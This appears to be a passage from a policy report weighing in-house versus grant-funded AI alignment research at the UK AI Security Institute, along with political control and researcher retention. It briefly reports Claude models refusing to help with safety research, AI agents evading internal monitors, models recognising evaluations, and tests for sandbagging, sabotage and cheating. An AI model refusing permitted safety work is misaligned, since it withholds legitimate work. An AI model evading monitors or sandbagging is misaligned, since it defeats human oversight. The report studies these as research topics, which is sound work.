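An in-house researcher then costs £203,800 a year, so £10 million pays for 49. A university researcher costs £110,200. If the government spends £500,000 of the £10 million on three staff to select and monitor the grants, the remaining £9.5 million pays for 86 university researchers. That £9.5 million would fund 21 grants a year at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000, nine at the top of the published range, or 190 at the bottom.

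The university figure seems about right, judging by the grant in Tübingen. The grant pays for ten researcher-years, and no first-round award exceeded £1 million, so each researcher-year costs at most £100,000, excluding any separate computing credits.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone:

| Assumption changed | In-house researcher-years | Researcher-years through grants |
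|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 86 |
| Outside researchers earn £105,000 too | 49 | 47 |
| Outside overheads are 100% of labour costs | 49 | 61 |
| Computing costs £200,000 per researcher | 27 | 35 |
| Computing costs £500,000 per researcher | 15 | 17 |

Pay is the biggest source of the cost difference between grants and in-house research. Grants look cheap because universities pay junior researchers badly, and the advantage disappears if the money goes to a nonprofit that competes with AISI for staff. Resolution, for example, says its pay is well above academic and nonprofit norms. A government that wants experienced people who could otherwise work for a developer should expect to pay about the same whether it employs them or funds them elsewhere.

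For the same reason, 86 researcher-years from universities aren't necessarily worth more than 49 in-house. Most of the university years come from people near the start of their careers. A professor supervises them, often at little cost to the grant, and that supervision may be what makes the grant good value.

The count leaves out money from other funders. OpenAI's contribution added about a quarter to what everyone else had put into the Alignment Project. A company or charity can easily add to a grant fund, but it would be much more awkward for OpenAI to pay the salaries of the officials who test its models.

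Both options start slowly. The Alignment Project announced its winners nearly seven months after it opened, and a university might then need another three months to recruit. If new in-house staff arrive after six months on average, and the Treasury takes back unspent money, three years of funding would buy about 123 researcher-years in-house or 187 through grants. Without the delays, it would buy 147 or 259.

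An established in-house team can change direction faster than a grant programme, but the government has to pay for the team every year, including years when nothing urgent happens.

After three years, the in-house option leaves a team of about 49 people with shared tools and experience of many models, and the government has to keep paying them. Grants leave papers, free software and perhaps 50 or 60 research groups that know something about alignment. Some will find money elsewhere and continue, while others will return to their old subjects. The in-house team may not last either. AISI's alignment team lost some of its leading researchers within about a year of the fund's opening.

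### When AI systems do much of the research

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to write code, run experiments and look for proofs. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. By this measure, models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

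If results like this carry over to alignment, it makes sense to give each researcher far more computing power, which changes the comparison between staff and grants. With £500,000 of computing per person, grants buy only two more researcher-years than hiring does, and paying someone £105,000 instead of £45,000 raises the full cost of a researcher-year by just 16%. In that case, a government should hire or fund the better researcher, even at more than twice the salary.

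Slow grants also become a much bigger problem. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, models would have become almost five times as efficient between the day the Alignment Project opened and the day it announced its winners. If a team's proposal listed its experiments and monthly milestones, an AI agent might be able to do most of them in a week. The team would then need permission to spend the rest of the money on something more ambitious.

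Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is making larger grants and faster decisions. Its largest AI safety grant so far, approved for Resolution, is $160 million (about £120 million), more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the grant was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation, and that $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs.

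Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The grant comes to $2–4 million per person, or $0.7–1.3 million a year if it lasts three years. That is much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top row.

Resolution also argues that AI-run research favours large organisations. Developers may hold back their best models for long periods, or share them only with groups that have excellent security. One organisation with several research teams can pay for that security once, but 21 separate grant-holders would each have to arrange their own. This is an argument for concentrating the money in a government institute or a big nonprofit. It is less persuasive for research that works well on open models, such as the study of midtraining.

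But choosing experiments efficiently is only part of research, and the tasks in *TasteVal* may be easier to score than most questions about alignment. Resolution's founders think models still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and worry that mistakes in this judgement are very hard to catch. They wrote this before *TasteVal* came out, but a later test supports them. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task drawn from its own work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings.

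So the main shortage is likely to be of people who can direct a lot of AI-run research and notice when it has gone wrong. A traditional grant programme that spreads its money over many junior researchers isn't designed to find these people, but it may be how the next generation of them learns the subject. Resolution admits that it doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring, and that its hiring could take experienced researchers away from groups that do train them.

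### Whether researchers should also run the fund

Irving used to think that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged at AI developers, because of their access to models and computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take" and says there is much more room for independent research than he had realised. If he is right, somebody has to decide which of it deserves public money.

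In-house researchers have some clear advantages here because they know from their own tests where the difficulties are, as with models that recognise an evaluation, and can tell a promising idea from one that has already failed. They are also the most likely to use the results. OpenAI listed AISI's experience of running research grants and the large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed among its reasons for trusting AISI with the money.

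In-house researchers risk funding what they would have done themselves. The priority list was most detailed in areas where AISI's own people and collaborators had worked. But the winners include economists and cognitive scientists, so the independent panel and the open call may have limited this tendency.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri object for a different reason. In November 2026 they warned against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They think AISI should concentrate on work where it adds something unique, and they give becoming a research funder as an example of what to avoid. AISI had by then already run one of the largest funds in the field, so the question is whether it should do so again.

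By a rough estimate, the staff time is manageable, at around 3.5 person-years in the first year, or about 3% of AISI's technical staff. If two AISI researchers each spent an hour on every one of the 800 outlines, that would take about one person-year. Two days of help for each of the 101 shortlisted applicants would take almost another, and half a day a month for each of the 60 projects would add about 1.6 person-years a year.

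But that time comes mostly from the few people who understand alignment best, and the alignment team is only a small part of AISI. If the team has 15 researchers, the fund takes almost a quarter of their time. AISI could reduce that share by hiring administrators to handle budgets and reporting, and by asking outside experts to read more of the first-stage outlines. It would still need its own researchers to set priorities and advise the projects, which is where they contribute most.

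Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI partner with ARIA on one or more large research programmes, on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. AISI would help set the priorities and lend its technical teams. The same arrangement could work for alignment. ARIA would manage the grants, which would spare AISI the paperwork, but lending out the technical teams would use the scarce staff Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to protect.

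## What government gains from its own researchers, and what political control costs

Ministers can ask a government's own researchers to do more than publish papers. They can have them explain new findings, check developers' claims, help in an emergency, build tools for other testers and advise on international talks. This work adds to state capacity, a government's ability to understand a problem and act on it with its own people and tools. When the UK government founded AISI in 2023, ministers argued that they could not make effective AI policy until they understood the technology better. But contractors and academic panels can do some of this work too, and a minister can redirect a government team far more easily than a university.

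### A letter to the prime minister

The best-documented case of AISI advising ministers is a four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain how far this would go, and in particular whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

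They were more certain about current safety techniques. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that these had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Their main conclusion was that, if nothing changed, AI could improve faster than the means of overseeing and controlling it, and that serious harm could follow, though they said they remained highly uncertain.

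There is better evidence on how fast AI is improving than on how hard it is to oversee. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish on their own. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. The strongest models since then have improved faster still. There is no equally simple measure of how well people can oversee AI, although AISI published a report in May 2026 on whether oversight would become harder.

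The day after the letter, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript of his own exchange with Burnham about AI. Burnham read out two passages of the letter, including the directors' uncertainty, and then proposed four principles:

1. People stay in control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in.
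2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI brings the greatest possible benefit and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Some of the directors' caution was lost in public accounts of their letter. After reading one passage, Burnham added that self-improving AI seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but the transcript shows they were Burnham's own. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and does not mention how unsure AISI was.

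AISI clearly influenced what Burnham said. Its influence on policy is much harder to establish, because most of the measures that he announced or repeated that day had other likely origins:

| Measure | Other likely origin |
|---|---|
| AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda for 2027 | Burnham had promised this in September |
| The four principles | A Commons committee report two weeks earlier; talks with developers and other leaders |
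| Reviews of government cyber defences | An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before |
| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | The Budget |
| A cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | None known |
| AISI to publish details of international standards before the next G20 meeting | AISI's own paper on best practice in October |

The letter's most likely effects are the cabinet committee and the work on standards, neither of which requires developers to do anything. Burnham asked the companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, which they can decline.

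It is also unclear whether the letter changed Burnham's mind. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday, AISI's directors dated their letter Sunday, and he addressed the MPs on Monday. He may have already decided to give this warning and wanted a credible account of the evidence to quote, which AISI could supply at once.

A good contractor could probably have written much the same letter. In the early Cold War, American officials took many of their ideas about nuclear strategy from the RAND Corporation, an independent nonprofit. Ministers also listen to academic panels. When AISI changed its name in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, as a reason to consider risks from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

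But a new edition of that report takes about a year. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, it grows about fivefold in that time. In-house staff can update ministers within days and answer follow-up questions without a new contract.

Parliament has found AISI less responsive. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had asked to meet AISI in July 2026, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when MPs would be away. When a panel publishes its report, ministers, MPs and the public can all read it at the same time.

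### Checking claims and handling emergencies

Outsiders can check some of what developers claim by reading the developers' documents. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites several small teams that have done this. One team found that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities lets the chief executive override safety decisions.

Claims about how a company's systems behave are harder to check, because someone has to test the systems. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier developers use internally to catch misbehaving AI agents. A developer that relies on these monitors needs to know how easily an agent could get past them, and so does a government deciding whether to believe the developer.

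An academic panel can't run this kind of test. Wallsten notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but couldn't assess whether the frameworks reduced risk. A contractor could do the testing if developers gave it access, but ministers would still need someone to judge its work.

There is less evidence that AISI helps in an emergency. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered an investigation, an expert-led review and a check of every department's cyber defences. His office did not mention AISI in connection with any of them.

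AISI seems more useful for warning people beforehand. In spring 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and shared work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use advanced AI. In April two ministers told business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). A panel that meets a few times a year would struggle to give warnings this quickly, but a contractor with a standing agreement could.

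The closest AISI has come to an emergency caused by a model's own behaviour was the accident in its cyber tests that it disclosed in August. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI quickly declared an incident and ended the tests it was running. But AISI had also helped to cause the accident by switching off some of the models' safeguards, deliberately giving the agents internet access, and not telling them explicitly what they must not do there.

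A contractor could have made the same mistakes and stopped the tests just as fast, but the government could then have sent AISI to investigate. Because the mistakes were AISI's own, it had to investigate itself.

### Inspect, a tool for other testers

AISI's most widely used product may be Inspect, the testing software it released for free in spring 2024. Researchers use Inspect to set a task, let a model work through it in several steps, score the result and keep a full record. The same test can run on models from different companies, which makes the models easier to compare. AISI also offers more than 200 ready-made tests for use with Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main software.

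Two of the best-known independent evaluators rely on Inspect. METR built its own testing platform on top of it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. These included "sandboxes", sealed environments that keep an agent from damaging anything outside. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that everyone benefits more as more developers use the same framework. Other governments' testers also use Inspect.

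AISI needed the software for its own work, and its creator, J.J. Allaire, wanted governments, researchers and developers to have a common foundation. Evaluation teams had been writing much the same code separately. A shared tool saves them that effort, but a team that gives its software away needs other funding to maintain it. AISI had a public budget, and it had no AI model of its own to favour.

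Building Inspect and giving it away did not require civil servants. A government can buy testing software fairly easily, because it can describe what it needs in advance and check whether the product works. A nonprofit with a long grant would have had the same reasons to give the software away. AISI's main advantage was probably that its testers used Inspect every day and could tell the programmers what was missing. An academic panel would be a poor choice for this work, because software needs constant maintenance.

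In June 2026 AISI also published a guide to the systems it uses around Inspect to run untrusted code, track what researchers send to developers' models and host very large open models. Since Inspect is open source, its users could continue developing it if ministers closed AISI, but most other benefits of an in-house team would be harder to preserve.

### Dealing with other governments

A contractor or panel can advise negotiators, but only a government can make promises on behalf of a country. Having its own technical team gives it something to offer other governments. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share access, findings and staff. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, after both institutes had changed names and both countries had changed leaders, they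 published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

AISI also deepened its partnership with the Australian institute in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety that June. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings feed into daily dealings with companies, security partners and other countries. This claim is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

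Agreements to share research are much easier to reach than agreements to restrict developers. Wallsten notes that Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. British officials thought it too weak on governance and security, while American officials thought it went too far towards regulation. The disagreement was mostly political, so AISI's expertise could not settle it. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and those negotiations will be a better test of what a technical team adds.

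An academic panel may be better than a national institute at establishing shared facts. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, with the backing of more than 30 countries, and a government that distrusts Britain may still trust them. But the panel needed in-house help to get started, since AISI coordinated the first edition.

### What changed after the renamings

British ministers renamed AISI in February 2025 without needing a new law. Their announcement, reprinted by the industry body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), put national security and crime prevention first. AI Now, an American research institute, saw AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as part of a turn towards military uses of AI. Wallsten says both AISI and its American counterpart have "degraded".

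AISI's publications don't support that judgement on alignment. In the 25 blog posts it published before the renaming, AISI announced no experiments on whether models tend to misbehave or how to contain them if they do. Its first post on control came in April 2025, two months after the renaming, and its tests for misalignment, sandbagging and sabotage all followed. In late 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind also agreed to study how to monitor AI models' written reasoning.

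Ministers had left room for this, since the statement published by UK Parliament accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves".

AISI published more about crime after the renaming, including work on fraud and child sexual abuse material. Its series on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) ended four days before the renaming. The timing may be a coincidence, and the Red Team returned to safety cases that May.

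Publications are an imperfect guide, because some of the research that AISI published in spring 2025 must have begun before it was renamed. Nobody outside AISI can see which projects its staff dropped, or never proposed because they expected ministers to object.

The American renaming also did less immediate damage to research than Wallsten's account suggests. CAISI published its evidence on hijacked agents and cheating models after the Trump administration changed the institute's remit. The reported order of June 2026 to stop publishing such results was more harmful. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared on AISI's website the following month, so a foreign partner can sometimes help keep results public. Publication may have been easier because the model was Chinese and trailed the best American ones.

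In both countries, the new name did not reliably indicate what happened to the research. The serious threats are a minister who stops publication, a long gap without a permanent director, and a budget too small to hire anyone.

### Ways to limit political control

A government could protect its researchers in at least four ways, which guard against different threats:

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | What it gives up |
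|---|---|---|---|
| A law establishing the institute | Its existence and official purpose | Budget, leadership and choice of projects | The freedom to change its purpose quickly |
| A scientific board | The quality of the research and the choice of projects | Existence and budget | Some speed, and some of ministers' say over priorities |
| A multi-year budget | Jobs and long projects | Choice of projects and the right to publish | The chance to move the money elsewhere |
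| An endowed body outside government | Money and independence from ministers | The founders' influence and the staff's own mistakes | Inside access to ministers, and democratic control |

Britain has considered giving AISI a legal basis. Soon after taking office, Kyle told technology companies that a planned AI bill would turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and did not commit to giving AISI such powers.

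A law could also have limited AISI's research. If Parliament had enacted the original 2023 plan, which listed dangerous abilities but not tendencies, AISI might have needed an amendment before it could test whether models sabotage research. Wallsten warns that government bodies are nearly impossible to reform or close once they have lasted long enough to become entrenched.

Some American politicians want to go much further than protecting CAISI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. It would be harder for Congress to abolish such a body than it was for the president to repurpose CAISI. But a regulator with deadlines might have little time for open-ended alignment research.

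A scientific board would help most in choosing which research to do. The NIH already relies on outside experts to review its in-house scientists. A minister could fill a board with allies, so it matters a great deal who appoints the members. Wallsten cites research showing that politicians influence an agency most when they create it, because they set its mandate and the rules for appointments. The field is also small, so many of the best candidates would have ties to developers or to groups that want AISI's grants.

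Multi-year funding is the simplest of the four to arrange and would make long projects easier to plan. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of the £500 million from the Budget, which also covers protection for schools, hospitals and councils, was for AISI or over how many years when it announced the money. A later government could still cut a multi-year budget, but it would have to do so openly.

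The endowed body is Wallsten's own proposal, an institute with about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year, well away from any capital city. Donors would give the money irrevocably so that they couldn't use it to influence the research. If the institute spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $300 million to start. On the same terms, replacing AISI's £66 million a year would require an endowment of £1.65 billion.

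Research groups outside government can also be shut down. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, although the institute was highly influential and its funding had grown from about £1 million a year to several million. Wallsten therefore wants his institute to be independent of universities as well. He accepts that RAND, his model for the institute, had great influence without democratic oversight and made serious errors over Vietnam.

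Wallsten's institute could not replace AISI. Its scholars would study companies, governments and their incentives, which he says would not require access to private models. They could not test a company's newest model for deception, though they could examine whether the company's safety policy changes what it does.

AISI would probably benefit most from having both a multi-year budget and a scientific board with the right to report publicly when ministers block a result. Together, these would address the problem CAISI has had and leave AISI free to change direction when models change. An endowed institute would still be a useful addition, because its scholars could publicly criticise the government's AI policy, which is difficult for people who work for the prime minister.

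## Hiring and keeping researchers

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs concluded that AISI's work had depended on developers' cooperation and access to talent, and that the government should protect both. They also wanted Britain to keep its expertise up to date as AI changes. AISI pays well by public-sector standards but poorly compared with the companies whose models it tests. It has still hired more than 100 technical staff. Keeping them may be harder, since in 2026 it lost its chief scientist and several other leading alignment researchers.

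### What AISI pays

*(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an AI Security Institute (AISI) job advertisement that closed at the end of March 2026, offered £65,000 to £145,000 for work on how models misbehave. The pay consists of a base salary and a "technical allowance". AISI placed the job outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data specialists, saying it needed deep expertise in frontier AI.

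| Level | Total pay | Base salary, March 2026 | Base salary, later advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |

The allowance is the difference between the base salary and the total. In March it was more than half of a Level 7 researcher's pay. AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only, so a Level 7 researcher received a contribution of about £19,900 a year, equal to 14% of total pay.

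In its later advertisement for the whole Red Team, AISI raised base salaries and cut allowances by the same amounts. This left a Level 7 researcher's pay unchanged but added about £1,700 a year in pension contributions. The overall range is still £65,000 to £145,000, as it was in 2025, so inflation has reduced its value.

A university researcher on £45,000 would gain at least £20,000 a year by moving to AISI. But frontier developers pay experienced researchers much more than AISI does, and usually give them shares. A Level 7 researcher at AISI receives about £165,000 in pay and pension. If a developer offered her £300,000, staying would cost her £135,000 a year, and AISI has no higher level to promote her to.

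Nonprofits used to be less of a threat, but some, such as Resolution, now have a lot of money and pay well.

### How AISI hires

By law, British departments normally have to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, allows some exceptions, including temporary appointments of up to two years. A department can use a temporary appointment to hire an urgently needed specialist in weeks. But the specialist normally has to win an open competition to stay permanently, so the government may lose her just as she has learned the job.

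AISI filled its alignment posts by open competition. Applicants could face six stages, which is a lot to ask of someone who already has an offer from a developer. The stages were an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

The AI Security Institute's requirements were fairly flexible. It wanted at least one substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment and a year of professional programming, but it did not ask for a doctorate. It said it might be able to hire people of any nationality, but it strongly preferred those who could get a security clearance. It didn't give a contract length. Some people join on secondment, working at the institute temporarily while another organisation employs them.

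Four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute (AISI) job board in October 2026 were invitations to register interest, including one for a research director. AISI contacts people on such lists when a suitable post comes up, which could save time when somebody leaves. The alignment team had only one listing, for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents, even though several of its researchers had left that year. The team may have been recruiting in other ways, or it may have lacked the money or permission to replace them.

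### Why researchers accept lower pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers recruits early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and research "without product pressure". It also promises influence, arguing in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* that governments need technical expertise at their centre to act responsibly on AI. Any institute's recruiters would make it sound attractive, so people who have worked in government research are more reliable sources.

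The NIH has kept eminent scientists for decades while paying less than industry and much of academic medicine. Traficonte reports that the NIH's in-house scientists also can't accept consulting or speaking fees, or more than $150,000 a year in royalties from their inventions. The NIH took in $730 million in patent royalties between 2021 and 2023, largely because of the pandemic, and individual scientists received only $25.5 million of it.

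The scientists and managers Traficonte interviewed gave other reasons for working there. NIH scientists don't have to teach or constantly apply for grants. Some value the prestige and the sense of public service. NIH scientists can also influence policy, because a scientist can take a problem to the head of her institute, who can tell the NIH director, who has a direct line to the White House. At Livermore, the deputy director for science and technology said it was satisfying to answer questions from Washington.

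There is a little evidence beyond interviews. In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that sharing royalties with researchers in government-run laboratories did not meaningfully change their behavior. But royalties are an uncertain bonus, and a scientist who ignores them might still leave for double the salary.

The NIH's experience may not carry over to alignment research. Its scientists compare their jobs with university posts, where they would have to raise their own money. Alignment researchers at a developer don't apply for grants either, and they have more computing power and better access to models than AISI can offer. The NIH also gives successful scientists tenure. The interviews excluded most people who disliked government work, because they had already left.

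Geoffrey Irving still praises AISI after leaving it, which makes his account useful evidence. But he now thinks more research is possible outside the developers than he used to, which suggests that access may not keep people at AISI for long. A researcher who agrees with him has less reason to stay at either a developer or AISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can offer researchers influence that a university mostly can't. In the job advertisement, it told applicants that it had found Claude models refusing to help with safety research, and that Anthropic had then tested for the problem and fixed it in the next model. AISI's research reports don't claim credit for the fall in refusals, and the advertisement was written to recruit people, but its account gives researchers who believe it a good reason to turn down a higher salary.

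Working conditions may also help AISI hire and keep researchers. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* (2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said big development pushes could require more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. AISI offers at least 25 days of annual leave, extra breaks for whole teams, and hybrid working. People with young children may be willing to give up a good deal of pay for these conditions.

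But studying the dangers of AI can be distressing, even in a government job. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, summarises a Financial Times report that several AISI employees had stepped away from work because of their mental health. Researchers who study these dangers described anxiety and burnout. Some people may therefore be worn out by the same work that attracted them to AISI, and higher pay would do little to prevent it.

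Ministers can easily take away the freedom to publish, as reportedly happened to CAISI's staff in 2026. Young researchers who can't show their work to future employers take a career risk by staying. This may matter less to senior researchers, who already have a reputation.

### Who has left AISI

Ilott and Leung were AISI's director and chief technology officer when they wrote *Our First Year*, a year after the Bletchley summit. By autumn 2026 both had left those posts, and AISI had had at least three directors, one of them interim.

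Some of the best-known people who left, such as Adam Beaumont, stayed in government. The Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, is also security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. Other people who left, including Irving and several members of the alignment team, went to Resolution.

None of these people went to a frontier developer, but they are too few and too senior to show where most leavers go. Junior researchers' moves to companies such as Anthropic generally aren't announced. Moves to developers also raise questions about a tester's impartiality.

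Pay doesn't explain all of these departures. Irving was moving back to California for family reasons. AISI had opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, partly to "tap global talent", according to *Our fourth progress report*, but the March 2026 advertisement listed only workplaces in Britain. An American office might not have kept Irving, but it could help AISI hire or keep other researchers who don't want to live in Britain.

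How much all this matters depends on how long people usually stay. Suppose an institute has 100 research posts, everyone stays for the same length of time, and each post is then empty for six months:

| Length of stay | Hires needed each year | Posts empty at any time | Posts held by someone with over a year's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 2 years | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 years | 22 | 11 | 67 |

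If researchers stayed four years instead of two, the institute would have 27 additional experienced researchers without adding posts. A moderate pay rise that achieved this would be good value. Researchers also gain experience quickly in this field. AISI ran two rounds of sabotage tests about five months apart, and in that time it moved from testing Opus 4.5 to testing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

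Some turnover is healthy. An institute that nobody ever left would have few people with recent experience of how developers work, and its methods could become outdated. People also come back, as Henry de Zoete did in 2026.

### Job security without tenure

None of the American national laboratories gives its scientists tenure, but Livermore offers job security that may be almost as good. Traficonte explains that a scientist there who fails to win money from the laboratory's internal fund doesn't lose her job, because there is always another funded project to join. Bruce Tarter, a former director, wrote that engineers could look forward to many different assignments over a career. Early-career scientists also face less pressure to publish than at a university.

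This is possible partly because Livermore is so big. It employs more than 9,000 people, and in fiscal year 2023 its internal fund alone supported 260 projects. AISI couldn't easily make the same promise with its much smaller staff.

A junior academic on a grant has much less security. Alignment Project grants, for example, are meant to last two years at most. When a grant ends, the professor usually keeps her post, but the researcher she hired needs a new job. A researcher on a one-year contract may have to start applying for jobs after six months, when the project has produced little to show an employer.

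Livermore's arrangement protects a scientist's job but doesn't guarantee that she can keep working on the same subject. If an alignment project there lost its funding after three years, its researchers might move to work on fusion or nuclear warheads, leaving the laboratory without an alignment team. An academic whose grant ends could at least look for another alignment job.

### The American dismissals of 2025

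Newly hired civil servants in the United States are on probation, usually for one or two years, and are much easier to dismiss during that time. On the first day of Trump's second term, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing employees on probation.

The US AI Safety Institute was so new that virtually all its staff were on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Dismissing everyone on probation would have left it with almost no staff. Experienced officials hired from elsewhere in government could also have been on probation, because civil servants may have to serve it again when they change agencies or become managers for the first time.

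That didn't happen. The administration later added a paragraph to the memo clarifying that it was not directing agencies to fire these employees. In March 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition".

NIST lost staff in the dismissals of early 2025, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute, by then renamed, had "experienced departures". Neither fact establishes how many of the institute's own researchers were dismissed and how many resigned. Traficonte quotes an April 2025 report in *Nature* that the administration had cut many thousands of jobs at science agencies, including NIST, but that exact totals were hard to establish because the departments had not released them. The institute tested models and published results later in 2025, so it would be wrong to describe it as gutted early that year.

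Threatened job cuts can hurt retention even if they never happen. A researcher who recently turned down a developer's salary for a government job may start answering recruiters' emails when she reads that she could lose that job. The people with the best alternatives are likely to leave first. Former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in 2026 asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, so CAISI's employees may still have felt insecure long after the memo.

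The memo applied to civil servants. Nearly all scientists at the national laboratories work for contractors, so even recent hires among them were not on federal probation. A government that wanted to protect a new alignment team from this risk could place it in a contractor-run laboratory. It could also hire in stages, so that the whole team is never on probation at once.

### What leaves with a researcher

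When a researcher leaves, her employer loses her knowledge as well as her labor. She may know which ideas have already failed, which strange results turned out to be bugs, how a particular model behaves when a prompt looks like a test, and who at a developer will answer questions outside working hours. Very little of this goes into published papers, and her successor may spend months rediscovering it.

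Shared software preserves some of this knowledge. Many people have contributed to Inspect, so AISI doesn't depend on the tool's creator to understand it, and AISI has also released parts of the software around it. Inspect can record exactly what a model did, but deciding which of thousands of transcripts to worry about still takes experience.

Teaching also helps an institute keep expertise when specialists leave. A specialist named Wallich and a colleague at AISI developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Wallich now manages a fellowship for AI safety researchers at the Constellation Institute. The civil servants still have what they learned, and the fellowship may produce researchers whom AISI can hire. But a short course for officials can't replace someone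 who knows how to test a model for deception.

Written methods are most useful when outsiders can check them. The university researchers who corrected AISI's theorem about debate, or others like them, could continue that work now that Irving has left. Outsiders can't do this for the sensitive research that AISI keeps private, so AISI needs good internal records of that research and at least two people who know each project well.

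Overlap between teams gives more protection. The Red Team's three groups, on alignment, misuse and control, share methods and tools, and AISI says that many of their most important projects use people from all three. The NIH also encourages collaboration, and now counts significant teamwork in tenure decisions. Traficonte cites an internal assessment in which 71% of the NIH's in-house researchers had collaborated with other laboratories over three years.

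Overlapping expertise within a single team is less reliable, because close colleagues sometimes leave together, as several members of AISI's alignment team did. The Red Team's alignment researchers can continue testing models, but much of their expertise is in experiments, while the alignment team had begun with theory.

Making researchers easier to replace could also weaken their incentive to develop good ideas, as it does for employees in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model. If a researcher writes down everything she knows and trains two colleagues to do her job, she loses some of her bargaining power. An institute can make up for this by giving her public credit for the methods and software and counting them toward promotion. This recognition would help her find a job elsewhere, but it would also give her a reason to document her work properly before she left.

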